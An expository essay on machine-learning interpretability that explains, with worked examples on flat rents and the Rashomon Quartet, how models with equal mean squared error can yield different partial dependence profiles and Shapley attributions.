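# Why models with equal mean squared error can give conflicting explanations

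## Prediction error, partial dependence and feature attribution

A regression model takes a list of features, such as a flat's district and number of rooms, and returns a number, such as a predicted rent. Analysts judge a model by how close its predictions come to the real outcomes. Often they also want an explanation of which features change the prediction, in which direction, and by how much. High accuracy does not determine that explanation. In *Performance is not enough*, Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) trained a linear model, a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network on one synthetic dataset and tuned them until they had practically the same error on separate test data, but each model still related the outcome to the features differently.

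The usual measure of error in regression is the mean squared error (MSE). For each of n test cases, subtract the prediction f(xᵢ) from the outcome yᵢ, square the difference, and average:

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

The square root of the MSE, called the RMSE, is in the same units as the outcome, such as dollars instead of squared dollars. R-squared, defined as R² = 1 − MSE / Var(y), compares the MSE with the variance of the outcomes over the same cases. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average outcome scores 0. Analysts compute these numbers on held-out data, which was not used to fit the model, because a flexible model can memorise its training cases and still predict new ones badly. On a fixed test set, two models with equal MSE also have equal RMSE and equal R².

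Here are four invented test flats and the rents that two models predict for them. Rents are in hundreds of dollars, and the district grade runs from 0 (poor) to 2 (good).

| Flat | Rooms | Grade | Rent | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 13 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 17 | 15 |

Model A is the formula 1 + 2 × rooms + rooms × grade. Model B is 5 + 5 × grade, which doesn't use rooms. Both miss every rent by exactly 1, so both have an MSE of 1 and an RMSE of 1, or a hundred dollars. The variance of the four rents is 30.75, so both models have an R² of about 0.967.

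### Partial dependence profiles

A reader can see what each feature does in formulas this short, but most models in use are far too long for that. In *Greedy function approximation*, Friedman (2001) developed gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and proposed the partial dependence (PD) profile as a way to examine the resulting model.

Write v for a value of the feature of interest and c for the values of all the other features. The profile averages the prediction over the distribution p of the others:

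PD(v) = ∫ f(v, c) p(c) dc

Nobody knows p exactly, so Friedman estimates the integral by an average over the rows of the data, where cᵢ stands for the other features of row i:

PD(v) = (1/n) · Σ f(v, cᵢ)

In practice the analyst overwrites one column of the table with a single value, leaves the other columns as they are, runs the model on every row and averages the predictions, and then does the same for the next value. For rooms in Model A the calculation goes like this:

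| Rooms set to | Flat 1 (grade 0) | Flat 2 (grade 0) | Flat 3 (grade 2) | Flat 4 (grade 2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 17 | 17 | 13 |

The last column is the profile, a straight line that rises by 3, or $300, for each extra room. For Model B, every row of the same table would be 5, 5, 15, 15, with an average of 10, so its profile for rooms is flat. The two models have the same MSE but conflicting explanations, because the predicted rent rises steeply with the number of rooms in one and does not depend on it in the other.

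Each flat's column in the table shows how its predicted price would change with its number of rooms. This is the flat's individual conditional expectation curve, and the PD profile is the average of all such curves. In Model A, an extra room adds 2 in a district of grade 0 and 4 in a district of grade 2, so the profile's slope of 3 is wrong for both. Friedman presented the profile as a useful summary when a feature's effect does not depend too strongly on the other features, and gave an example where it does. In a boosted model of 13,317 garnets, the predicted titanium content hardly varies with gallium where zirconium is lowest but varies more and more with it as zirconium rises, which a single averaged curve for gallium cannot show.

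Some cells of the table also depend on predictions for flats that are not in the test set. For example, the first line uses Model A's prediction for a one-room flat in a grade 2 district twice, but no test flat has that combination. How a profile changes when such cases make up much of the average is a separate topic.

### Shapley attributions

A PD profile covers the whole range of one feature, whereas a feature attribution assigns each feature a number for its contribution to a single prediction. Model A predicts 17 for flat 4, which is 7.5 more than its average prediction of 9.5 over the four flats. A feature attribution divides this difference between the flat's four rooms and its good district.

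Feature attributions are defined by comparison with an average prediction. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) calls the difference between a prediction and this average the gap. It calls the cases that supply the average the background distribution, which is usually a subset of the training data. The attributions explain why a prediction is so high or so low compared with those cases, so a different background would give different contributions for the same model and the same flat.

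To divide the gap, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took over a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley had devised in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a team among its members. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. The rule needs a payoff for every subset S of the features, including the empty one, so there has to be some way to run the model when only part of the features are known. The common choice is to keep the case's own values for the features in S and to fill in the rest from the background:

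V(S) = average, over background cases z, of f(x for the features in S, z for the others)

This is the PD calculation again, and SLDS LMU's *Shapley Values for Local Explanations*, a set of lecture slides, defines the payoff as the PD function of the subset. (It is the marginal version; a conditional version, which fills in the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones, can give different results when features depend on each other.)

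The payoffs V for flat 4 in Model A are calculated with the four flats as background. When nothing is known, V is the average prediction, 9.5. When only the number of rooms is known, V is the PD profile for rooms at 4, which is 13 in the table above. When only the grade is known, V is 11, the average of Model A's predictions for the four flats with their grade set to 2 (5, 9, 13 and 17). When both are known, V is the prediction for flat 4, 17.

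Now reveal the features one at a time. If rooms come first, the value goes from 9.5 to 13 and then to 17, which credits rooms with 3.5 and the grade with 4. If the grade comes first, the value goes from 9.5 to 11 and then to 17, which credits the grade with 1.5 and rooms with 6. Neither order has a better claim than the other, and the Shapley attribution is the average over both: 4.75 for rooms and 2.75 for the grade. For m features there are m! orders, and the average over them comes to

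φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ V(S ∪ {k}) − V(S) ]

where the sum runs over all subsets S that leave out feature k. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S precede k.

The two contributions add up to 7.5, the whole gap between f(x) and the average prediction. Contributions always add up to this gap, because the steps in any single order go from V of the empty set to V of the full set, and averaging over orders does not change their sum. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They showed that, once the method for filling in unknown features is fixed, Shapley's rule is the only additive attribution that satisfies local accuracy and two other conditions. The first is that a missing feature receives zero attribution. The second, consistency, is that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its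 attribution does not fall.

Model B's average prediction is 10 and its prediction for flat 4 is 15. The same procedure assigns 5 to the grade and 0 to rooms. Rooms therefore contribute nothing to flat 4's high predicted rent in model B, but they are the main reason for it in another model with the same MSE.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed integrated gradients for neural networks. The method follows a straight line from a chosen baseline input to the case being explained. Each feature's credit is its value minus its baseline value, multiplied by the average slope of the prediction in that feature along the line. The credits add up to the prediction for the case minus the prediction at the baseline.

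### Additive models

A model is additive when it is a sum of separate functions of single features:

f(x) = c₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₘ(xₘ)

Model B is additive, but Model A is not because its last term multiplies rooms by grade. This term is an interaction, meaning that no sum of one-feature functions can reproduce it. A short proof shows that the PD profile and the Shapley attribution carry the same information for additive models.

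Take the PD profile of feature k. Overwriting column k with v changes only the term gₖ, and all the other terms average to constants. Hence PDₖ(v) = gₖ(v) + constant. Now take the Shapley attribution. Revealing feature k swaps the background's average of gₖ for the case's own gₖ(xₖ), and the size of the swap does not depend on which features are already known. Every order therefore gives the same credit:

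φₖ = gₖ(xₖ) − average of gₖ = PDₖ(xₖ) − average prediction

provided that the same rows serve for the profile and for the background. Plot the attributions of many cases against their values of feature k, and the points lie on the PD curve, shifted down by the average prediction.

In a linear model each gₖ is a weight times the feature, wₖxₖ, so the formula simplifies to φₖ = wₖ(xₖ − mean of xₖ). The PD profile is a straight line of slope wₖ, and its height above the average prediction at xₖ is φₖ. For the grade of flat 4 in Model B this gives 5 × (2 − 1) = 5, as before. The contributions are added to the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee state the same formula but add the contributions to the model's intercept, which is correct only when the products of each weight and its feature's mean sum to zero, as they do when every feature has a mean of zero.

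*SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (Mayer, 2022) proves the correspondence between partial dependence and SHAP plots for boosted trees, including models that are additive in only some features. It illustrates the result with two models of final cost, fitted to 82,017 synthetic workers' compensation claims with ten features. In the first model, each tree could split only once, which rules out interactions, and the two kinds of plot were parallel. Being female, for instance, raised the logarithm of the expected cost by about 0.32, everything else equal, an increase in expected cost of roughly 38 per cent. The second model allowed interactions among all features except sex and the date of the accident. The plots stayed parallel for those two features, but for the others the SHAP values scattered vertically, because cases with the same value of a feature received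 different attributions.

In model A, the scatter comes from the interaction between rooms and grade. Flats 3 and 4 both have a grade of 2, but the grade's attribution is 2.25 in flat 3 and 2.75 in flat 4. The gap of 7.5 for flat 4 splits into 3.5 for rooms alone (13 − 9.5), 1.5 for the grade alone (11 − 9.5), and 2.5 that appears only when both are known. Shapley's rule gives half of this remainder to each feature, while single-feature PD profiles leave it out. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees (2024)* states that, in general, PD plots capture the main effects, and SHAP values combine main effects with interactions of every order. A conflict between two additive models is therefore visible with either tool. With interactions, two models can have the same PD profile for a feature but different attributions for it in individual cases.

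How much accuracy an additive model loses depends on the data. Friedman fitted boosted trees to the garnet data and to a survey of 9,409 shopping mall customers, and measured each model's average absolute error as a fraction of the error of the best constant prediction. For customers' incomes, the additive model had an error of 0.60, compared with 0.59 for larger trees, and its partial dependence plots described the model completely. For the garnets, the additive model had an error of 0.58, compared with 0.48 for trees with six terminal nodes.

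### The Rashomon set

The idea that many models may fit equally well is called the "Rashomon Effect", after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), in which four witnesses to a violent incident report the same facts but tell very different stories. *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) contrasts statisticians who assume a particular model of how nature produced the data with those who treat the mechanism as unknown and judge a model by its predictions. Breiman used the Rashomon Effect as one argument against the first group. If many different equations reach about the same minimum error, it is hard to justify inferring nature's mechanism from the one that happened to have the lowest error.

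Breiman's example is a linear regression with 30 candidate variables, from which the analyst wants the best five. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five (142,506, to be exact). Analysts usually take the subset with the lowest residual sum of squares, which is the MSE times the number of cases, but many others may lie within 1 per cent of it. Breiman then supposes three such equations:

| Equation | Variables | Weights, in the same order |
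|---|---|---|
| 1 | x3, x8, x12, x17, x27 | 3.8, −0.6, 83.2, −2.1, 3.2 |
| 2 | x5, x6, x15, x21, x22 | 4.6, 0.01, 12.0, 17.5, 0.2 |
| 3 | x2, x7, x8, x11, x28 | 9.3, 22.0, −13.2, 3.4, 7.2 |

No variable appears in all three equations. Only x8 appears in two, with a weight of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other. Because the models are linear, the weights are also the slopes of the PD profiles, and 29 of the 30 variables have a flat profile in at least two of the three equations. The equations are illustrative and don't come from a named dataset, but Breiman also reported trials of the same effect with other kinds of model. Removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. A small neural network, fitted 100 times to simple three-dimensional data, each time from random starting weights, reached 32 distinct solutions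 with about equal test error. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) concludes that people who assume a data model would not be able to determine which model generated the data.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the effect into a set with a definite boundary. Fix a model family F (all linear models in certain features, say), a loss L such as squared error, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set is then

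R(ε) = { f in F : expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of the reference model + ε }

The reference model is often the best in the family, but it doesn't have to be. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a flowchart that a hospital already uses to predict injury severity. Since nobody can observe the expected loss over a population, they also define an empirical set from the average loss in a sample.

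Other papers define the boundary of the set slightly differently. *Variable Importance Clouds (2019)* uses a proportional tolerance and admits every model whose loss is at most (1 + ε) times the best. Laberge and colleagues set a fixed ceiling on the loss, so the set is empty if the ceiling is too low. *Rashomon in the Streets (2025)* averages the loss over a validation set and requires all models to be trained on the same data. These differences matter when comparing results. If the best model has an MSE of 100, an added tolerance of 5, a proportional tolerance of 0.05 and a ceiling of 105 all describe the same set. A model at the edge of that set has an RMSE of 10.25, compared with 10 for the best model, so a slack of 5 per cent in MSE is only about 2.5 per cent in RMSE.

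The Rashomon set depends on the model family as well as the tolerance. With Model B as the reference and a tolerance of zero, Model A belongs to the set if the family allows products of features, but not if it contains only linear models. A narrow family can make an explanation look more certain than the data warrant, because it excludes models that would contradict that explanation.

### Disagreement between explanation methods

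A separate literature studies conflicts between explanation methods applied to the same model, rather than conflicts between models. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) examines cases where these methods disagree about the same prediction. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 said they had often run into such contradictions. The researchers then compared six methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One model was a neural network with seven features for COMPAS, a score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. On this model, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods each gave negatively correlated feature rankings for several defendants. When the researchers asked practitioners how they deal with such conflicts, 86 per cent of the responses amounted to an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite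 method, or to not knowing.

Attribution methods can conflict in this way even on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credit the whole increase to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley's rule credits each feature with one half, because neither can raise the minimum without the other. Both answers are correct by their own definitions, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, argues more generally that no attribution is free of assumptions, and that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions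 one prefers.

Choosing one explanation method removes that problem, but equally good models can still give conflicting explanations. Laberge and colleagues control the variability of the explainer and study only what changes when the model does. The Shapley calculation, the background and the flat were the same for models A and B, yet the contribution of rooms was 4.75 in one and 0 in the other.

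## Why equal error does not determine the model

Many functions have the same MSE because the MSE reduces a whole function to a single number. The further these functions are from the best possible predictor, the more they can differ from each other.

### Excess error and the 2r bound

Let f⋆(x) be the average outcome among all cases with features x. For the flats, this is the average rent of all flats with a given number of rooms and district grade. No function of the same features has a lower MSE than f⋆. It still has some error, because flats with the same number of rooms and district grade rent for different amounts. Its MSE is the noise variance, σ².

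For any other model f, write the error as y − f = (y − f⋆) + (f⋆ − f), square it and average over the population (E stands for this average):

MSE(f) = E[(y − f⋆)²] + 2 E[(y − f⋆)(f⋆ − f)] + E[(f − f⋆)²]

The middle term is zero. Among cases with the same features, f⋆ − f is a constant and y − f⋆ averages to zero, by the definition of f⋆. Hence

MSE(f) = σ² + E[(f − f⋆)²]

The last term is the excess error, r². The noise variance is the same for every model, so two models with equal MSE also have equal r. Now treat the root mean square difference between two models, d(f, g) = √E[(f − g)²], as a distance. The models with a given MSE are then the points at distance r from f⋆, which form a sphere around it, and two points on a sphere are at most one diameter apart:

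d(f, g) ≤ 2r

The two models are farthest apart when g = 2f⋆ − f. This g is the mirror image of f: where f is too low, g is too high by the same amount, and vice versa. More generally, d² = 2r²(1 − ρ), where ρ measures how closely the two models' deviations from f⋆ align. It is 1 for identical models and −1 for mirror images. Models with unrelated deviations (ρ = 0) are about 1.41r apart.

Because r is the square root of the excess error, it can be sizeable even when the excess error is a tiny part of the MSE. With a noise variance of 0.1225 and an MSE of 0.125, the excess error is 0.0025, or 2 per cent of the MSE, but r is 0.05, or 14 per cent of the RMSE. Suppose that f⋆ rises by 0.04 for each standard deviation of some feature that is independent of the others. Adding r times the standardised feature to f⋆ changes the slope to 0.09, while subtracting it changes the slope to −0.01. Both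 models have an MSE of 0.125, but the prediction rises with the feature in one and falls in the other. Equal MSE does not determine the sign of such an effect whenever the effect is smaller than r.

In practice nobody knows f⋆. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, use an identity that does without it:

d(f, g)² = 2 · [ MSE(f) + MSE(g) − 2 · MSE(average of f and g) ]

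Models A and B from the rent example differ by 2, 0, 2 and 2 on the four flats, a mean squared difference of 3. Their average predicts 4, 5, 14 and 16, which is wrong only for flat 2, by 1, so its MSE is 0.25. The identity gives the same mean squared difference, 2 × (1 + 1 − 0.5) = 3. The 2r bound also follows from the identity, because the average of two models cannot have an MSE below σ². If two models with the same MSE disagree, neither is the best available, because the identity implies that their average has an MSE lower by d²/4.

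### The Rashomon couple

In an appendix to the paper on their four models, Biecek and colleagues work out a smaller example, the "Rashomon couple", in which the truth is known and there is no noise. A single feature x is uniform on [−1, 1], and the outcome is

f⋆(x) = sign(x) · |x|^a, with a = (√3 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.366

This curve is steep near zero and flattens out towards both ends. One model family contains the lines b₁x and the other the steps b₀ · sign(x), which are decision trees with a single split at zero. Each family has one parameter, and least squares gives

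b₁ = E[x · f⋆] / E[x²] = 3/(a + 2) = 1.268

b₀ = E[|f⋆|] = 1/(a + 1) = 0.732

The MSE of each fit is the mean square of f⋆ minus the mean square of the fit:

MSE of the line = 1/(2a + 1) − 3/(a + 2)²

MSE of the step = 1/(2a + 1) − 1/(a + 1)²

The two are equal when √3 · (a + 1) = a + 2, and solving this for a gives the odd-looking exponent. Both come to 0.5774 − 0.5359 = 0.0415. Without noise, all of this is excess error, so r is 0.204 and the largest possible distance is 0.407. The actual distance follows from

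d² = b₁²/3 − b₁b₀ + b₀² = 0.5359 − 0.9282 + 0.5359 = 0.1436

which makes d = 0.379, or 93 per cent of the maximum. A few values show why it is so large:

| x | Truth | Line | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.73 |

For x between 0 and 0.43, the line is too low and the step is too high. Between 0.43 and 0.69 both are too low, and above 0.69 the line is too high and the step is too low. Negative values of x mirror this pattern. The average of the two models, 0.634x + 0.366 · sign(x), has an MSE of 0.0056, less than a seventh of either model's MSE, but it belongs to neither family.

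With one feature, the PD profile is the same as the model. One profile rises by 1.268 per unit of x, and the other is flat except for a jump of 1.464 at zero. The average prediction is zero in both models, so the Shapley attribution of x equals the prediction. At x = 0.1, this is 0.13 in the linear model and 0.73 in the step model. The explanations conflict because neither model family contains the true function, and the best members of the two families mostly err in opposite directions. Correlated features, noise and a shortage of data are not the cause, since the example has none of them.

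### What "the same" can mean

Two models can be the same in several senses, some much stricter than others.

| What is equal | Condition | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | MSE(f) = MSE(g) | Which cases each model gets wrong, by how much and in which direction |
| Class labels | f and g are on the same side of a cut-off in every case | The numbers on either side of the cut-off, and the MSE |
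| Predictions on the data distribution | E[(f − g)²] = 0 | Predictions for combinations of features that do not occur |
| The function everywhere | f(x) = g(x) for every possible x | The internal form, such as the order of questions in a tree |

Models with equal MSE on a test set have the same sum of squared errors, but all of a model's error may fall on one case. For example, two models could price the first three flats exactly right, while one predicts 14 for flat 4 and the other predicts 18. The actual rent is 16, so each has an MSE of 1, like models A and B. Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) prove in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* that two models with an MSE of at most M over n predictions can differ by at most 2√(nM) on any one prediction, which is the gap of 4 in this example. They also prove that a flexible enough family contains a pair that reaches this limit. For 1,000 predictions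 and an MSE of 0.125, the limit is 22, about 63 times the RMSE.

A similar limit holds for groups. If a group makes up a share p of the population, then p times the mean squared difference between the models within that group is at most 4r². Two models with equal MSE therefore have a root mean square difference of at most 2r/√p in the group. In a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, they can differ by up to ten times as much as they do across the whole population.

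Class labels matter when someone makes a decision by comparing a prediction with a cut-off. The line and the step of the Rashomon couple are both positive for every positive x and negative for every negative x, so with a cut-off at zero they assign the same label, however far apart their predictions are. But models with equal MSE can also assign different labels. With a cut-off of $400, model A places flat 1 below the cut-off and model B places it above. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that, in several medical tasks, models with statistically indistinguishable performance made conflicting predictions for the same patient.

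Equal predictions on the data distribution are a far stricter requirement than equal error, and trained models usually meet it only approximately. Models with nearly equal predictions can still have very different slopes. Adding 0.01 · sin(1000x) to a model changes no prediction by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 10. Albini and colleagues make a related point about forecasts over several time steps. Even if the gap between two forecasts is capped at every step, one can rise where the other falls. They trained 19 kinds of neural network on 11 datasets and kept the models whose validation error was within 5 per cent of the best. In one Bitcoin forecast, 75 of the 173 remaining models predicted a rise over the following week and 98 predicted a fall.

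Two models that are the same function everywhere have the same PD profiles and Shapley attributions when these are computed on the same data. Explanations based on a model's internal form can still conflict. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two trees that both predict "yes" only when x₁ and x₂ are both true. One tree splits on x₁ first and the other on x₂. Gini importance, which credits each feature with the gain in purity at its splits, ranks the features differently in the two trees. If the features are independent and each is true half the time, the feature used second gets twice the credit.

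Different trees often compute the same function. On the COMPAS reoffending data, McTavish and colleagues found an average of 12,785 trees in the Rashomon set but only 2,135 different functions. Counting trees therefore overstates how many different models fit the data.

### Sampling error and near-ties

Exact ties are rare, but analysts seldom have grounds to treat small differences in MSE as real, because a test set only gives an estimate. If the residuals are Gaussian with variance s², the squared residuals have a variance of 2s⁴. The average of n of them has a standard error of s²√(2/n), so

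standard error of the MSE ≈ MSE · √(2/n)

The four models of Biecek and colleagues each have an MSE of about 0.125. On 1,000 test cases, an MSE of 0.125 has a standard error of about 0.006, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.114 to 0.136. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many cases. Biecek's essay *All models are wrong, so which ones are useful?* concludes that random fluctuation could make any of several near-best models rank first.

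Near-ties are also common because most of the MSE is often noise that every model shares. If the noise variance is 1, a model with an excess error of 0.04 has twice the excess error of a model with 0.02, but their MSEs are 1.04 and 1.02. Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, shows that in large samples, and for models that improve with more data at a certain range of rates, the sampling error of a cross-validated MSE is to first order the same whichever model it measures. (Cross-validation repeatedly fits a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest.)

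For the same reason, it is much easier to say which of two models is better than to say how good either is. Write u for the noise y − f⋆. On any one case, the squared errors of f and g differ by

(y − f)² − (y − g)² = 2u(g − f) + (f − f⋆)² − (g − f⋆)²

The term u², which dominates both squared errors, cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining noise term is multiplied by the difference between the two predictions, so the comparison is most precise for models that predict nearly the same values. Suppose the noise variance is 0.1225 and two mirror-image models have an r of 0.05, so their predictions are 0.1 apart. If each model is tested on its own set of 1,000 cases, the difference between their MSEs has a standard error of about 0.008. If both are tested on the same 1,000 cases and the analyst averages the case-by-case differences in squared error, the standard error is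 2 × 0.35 × 0.1/√1000, or about 0.002.

In Wager's simulation of 1,000 datasets with 1,600 cases each, random forests were clearly more accurate than boosted trees, but the histograms of their cross-validated errors were almost indistinguishable. When the two errors were compared within each dataset, the forest's was consistently lower. Guides to testing language models recommend paired comparisons for the same reason. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the gain in precision "free", and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that the variance of the difference between two models' scores can fall to zero when the scores are perfectly correlated.

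A paired test can find the better model, but it does not bring either model closer to f⋆. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) forecast the volatility of S&P 500 stocks with four kinds of neural network and three optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights. They trained each of the twelve combinations 13 times. Even with 564,795 test observations, only 7 of the 66 pairs of combinations differed detectably in expected error after a correction for multiple testing.

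In a further experiment, models trained with different optimizers started from the same weights and were given the data in the same order. Within each kind of network, the predictions of two such models differed by 5 to 17 per cent of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7 per cent. In the most extreme pair, the RMSEs matched to within 0.00002, but the predictions had a root-mean-square difference of 0.0593. By the triangle inequality, at least one of the two models must be 0.0296 or more from f⋆. The attributions also differed. Among the LSTMs, a type of network for sequences, those trained with the optimizer Muon placed a distinct band of weight on the middle of the 100-day history, whereas those trained with Adam relied more on recent days.

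### Noise and the size of the Rashomon set

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, tested whether noise enlarges the Rashomon set. They took 12 classification datasets, flipped up to 25 per cent of the labels at random, and listed every sparse decision tree of depth 4 whose error was close to the best. They made 25 random draws at each noise level. On average, both the number of trees in the set and the number of distinct patterns of labels they predicted grew with the noise. The patterns also tended to differ on more cases, except in two datasets that were probably noisy to begin with.

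Part of this growth follows from arithmetic. If each label flips with probability q, a model with an error rate of L on clean labels has an expected error rate of q + (1 − 2q)L on the noisy ones. At q = 0.25, the expected gap between any two models' error rates halves, so more models fall within a fixed tolerance of the best one. Semenova and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much the patterns can differ, which rises with the best model's error rate. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, two patterns can differ on at most about 13 per cent of cases on average if the best model errs on 5 per cent, and on at most about 45 per cent if it errs on 30 per cent. They don't derive a lower limit, and they say their case for a link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

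The experiment counted misclassified cases, so its result does not carry over directly to the MSE. Noise in the outcomes adds the same σ² to the MSE of every model, so it does not change the population Rashomon set when the added tolerance is fixed. With a proportional tolerance, such as 5 per cent, however, a larger MSE allows a larger excess error, and r can grow in proportion to the standard deviation of the noise. The standard error of a test MSE also grows with the MSE, so more models are statistically tied.

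For squared error, Semenova and colleagues prove a result about noise in the features. In ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, such noise acts like a stronger penalty. The Rashomon set then shrinks in volume, but the model family shrinks faster. The set therefore takes up a larger share of the family, which does not necessarily mean that it contains a wider range of explanations.

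*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) traces the Rashomon effect to two losses of information. One comes from randomness in the data, which nobody can reduce. The other comes from the limits of approximating the underlying process from finite data, which better data and algorithms can reduce. These correspond roughly to σ² and r². Rudin also attributes the effect to noise and expects it to be weaker in problems without noise. The Rashomon couple is an exception because it has no noise and its conflict comes entirely from r.

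### Whether better models would agree

Two models can disagree by at most 2r on the data distribution, so the limit is tighter for more accurate models. This limit can also apply to their explanations. When the features are independent, the difference between two PD profiles at a value v is the average of f − g over the other features. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the root mean square difference between the profiles is at most d(f, g), which is at most 2r. The profiles therefore converge as r shrinks to zero.

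Models can also agree without being accurate. Eaton and colleagues show this for families that contain the average of any two of their members. If two models in such a family have MSEs within ε of the family's best, they differ by at most 2√ε, even if the best model is poor. Linear models in a fixed set of features meet this condition. Breiman's five-variable equations do not, because the average of two of them can contain ten variables. The line and the step do not meet it either, because they come from different families.

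For neural networks, the average of two networks of size n is a network of size 2n. If both are close to the best for their size, d², the mean squared difference between their predictions, is at most about four times the drop in MSE from doubling the size. Eaton and colleagues note that this drop typically shrinks in proportion to n^(−γ), with γ between 0.05 and 0.5 for large networks. Halving the limit on d² therefore requires a network four times as large if γ = 0.5, and about a thousand times as large if γ = 0.1.

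*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* provides some evidence for this in practice. It found that medical models with higher capacity conflicted less because they were more accurate. Disagreement can also help improve models. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes a procedure for two models whose predictions differ by at least ε on a share α of cases. The procedure shows that at least one model is wrong and corrects it, which reduces that model's squared error by an amount of order αε².

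But this kind of progress can stall. In the volatility study by Cortesi and colleagues, a linear model with a few hand-made averages of past volatility had the lowest error in the main comparison, and none of the neural networks improved on it. When the data are this noisy, even a large reduction in r barely changes the MSE, so the MSE gives analysts little evidence that one model is closer to f⋆ than another.

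Combinations of features that never occur have no weight in E[(f − g)²], so a model's accuracy does not constrain its predictions for them. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data and the outcome equals their shared value. The models f = x₁ and g = x₂ both predict perfectly, with r = 0, but the partial dependence (PD) profile for x₁ has a slope of 1 for f and 0 for g.

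## Four models with the same error: a worked case

Features in real data are seldom exactly equal, but they are often strongly correlated, and real models are imperfect. Biecek and colleagues constructed a dataset with correlated features, the Rashomon Quartet, on which four ordinary models have the same mean squared error. They took the idea from Francis Anscombe, who in 1973 published four sets of eleven points with almost the same means, variances and regression line. One set follows a curve, and another owes its slope to a single outlying point. The Quartet instead fits four different models to the same data.

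### The data and the models

The Quartet has 1,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases. The outcome is

y = sin((3x₁ + x₂)/5) + ε

The three features are standard normal, and each pair has a correlation of 0.9. The third feature, x₃, is not in the formula, but it tends to be high when x₁ and x₂ are high.

The paper gives the noise ε as N(0, 1/3). The 1/3 must be the standard deviation, so the noise variance σ² is 1/9, or 0.111. The second number in this notation is usually the variance, but a variance of 1/3 would keep every model's RMSE above 0.577, and all four models have an RMSE of 0.354.

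| Model | Settings | R² | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | One weight per feature, no interactions | 0.7290 | 0.3535 |
| Decision tree | At most three levels of splits, and no split of a group of fewer than 250 cases | 0.7287 | 0.3537 |
| Random forest | 100 trees, with one randomly drawn feature available at each split | 0.7287 | 0.3537 |
| Neural network | Two hidden layers of 8 and 4 units; training stops once the slopes of the error are below 0.05 | 0.7290 | 0.3535 |

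r-causal's *rashomon quartet*, the documentation of a packaged copy of the data, lists the same settings. The forest and the network depend on random numbers, so refitting them changes the last digits. In *The Rashomon Quartet*, an online tutorial that refits all four models, R² ranges from 0.728 to 0.730. D'Agostino McGowan, who maintains the package, grew the tree with a different algorithm and still got 0.73 for every model.

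### The true profiles

With real data, nobody can check a PD profile against the truth. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, define what the truth would be: the PD profile of f⋆, the best possible predictor. In the Quartet f⋆ is known, so its profiles can be worked out exactly:

f⋆(x) = sin(0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂)

To get the profile for x₁, set x₁ to v and average over x₂. The sine of a sum splits into sin(0.6v) · cos(0.2x₂) + cos(0.6v) · sin(0.2x₂). The average of sin(0.2x₂) is zero by symmetry, and the average of cos(0.2x₂) for a standard normal x₂ is e^(−0.02), or 0.98. The same steps give the profile for x₂:

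PD₁(v) = 0.98 · sin(0.6v)

PD₂(v) = 0.84 · sin(0.2v)

PD₃(v) = 0

The true profile for x₁ rises steeply and levels off at about v = 2.6. The one for x₂ rises gently over the whole range of the data, and the one for x₃ is flat. The four models compare with this as follows:

| Feature | Truth | Tree | Linear model | Forest | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Rises, then levels off | Rises in a few steps | Rises in a straight line | Rises in many small steps | Rises, close to the sine |
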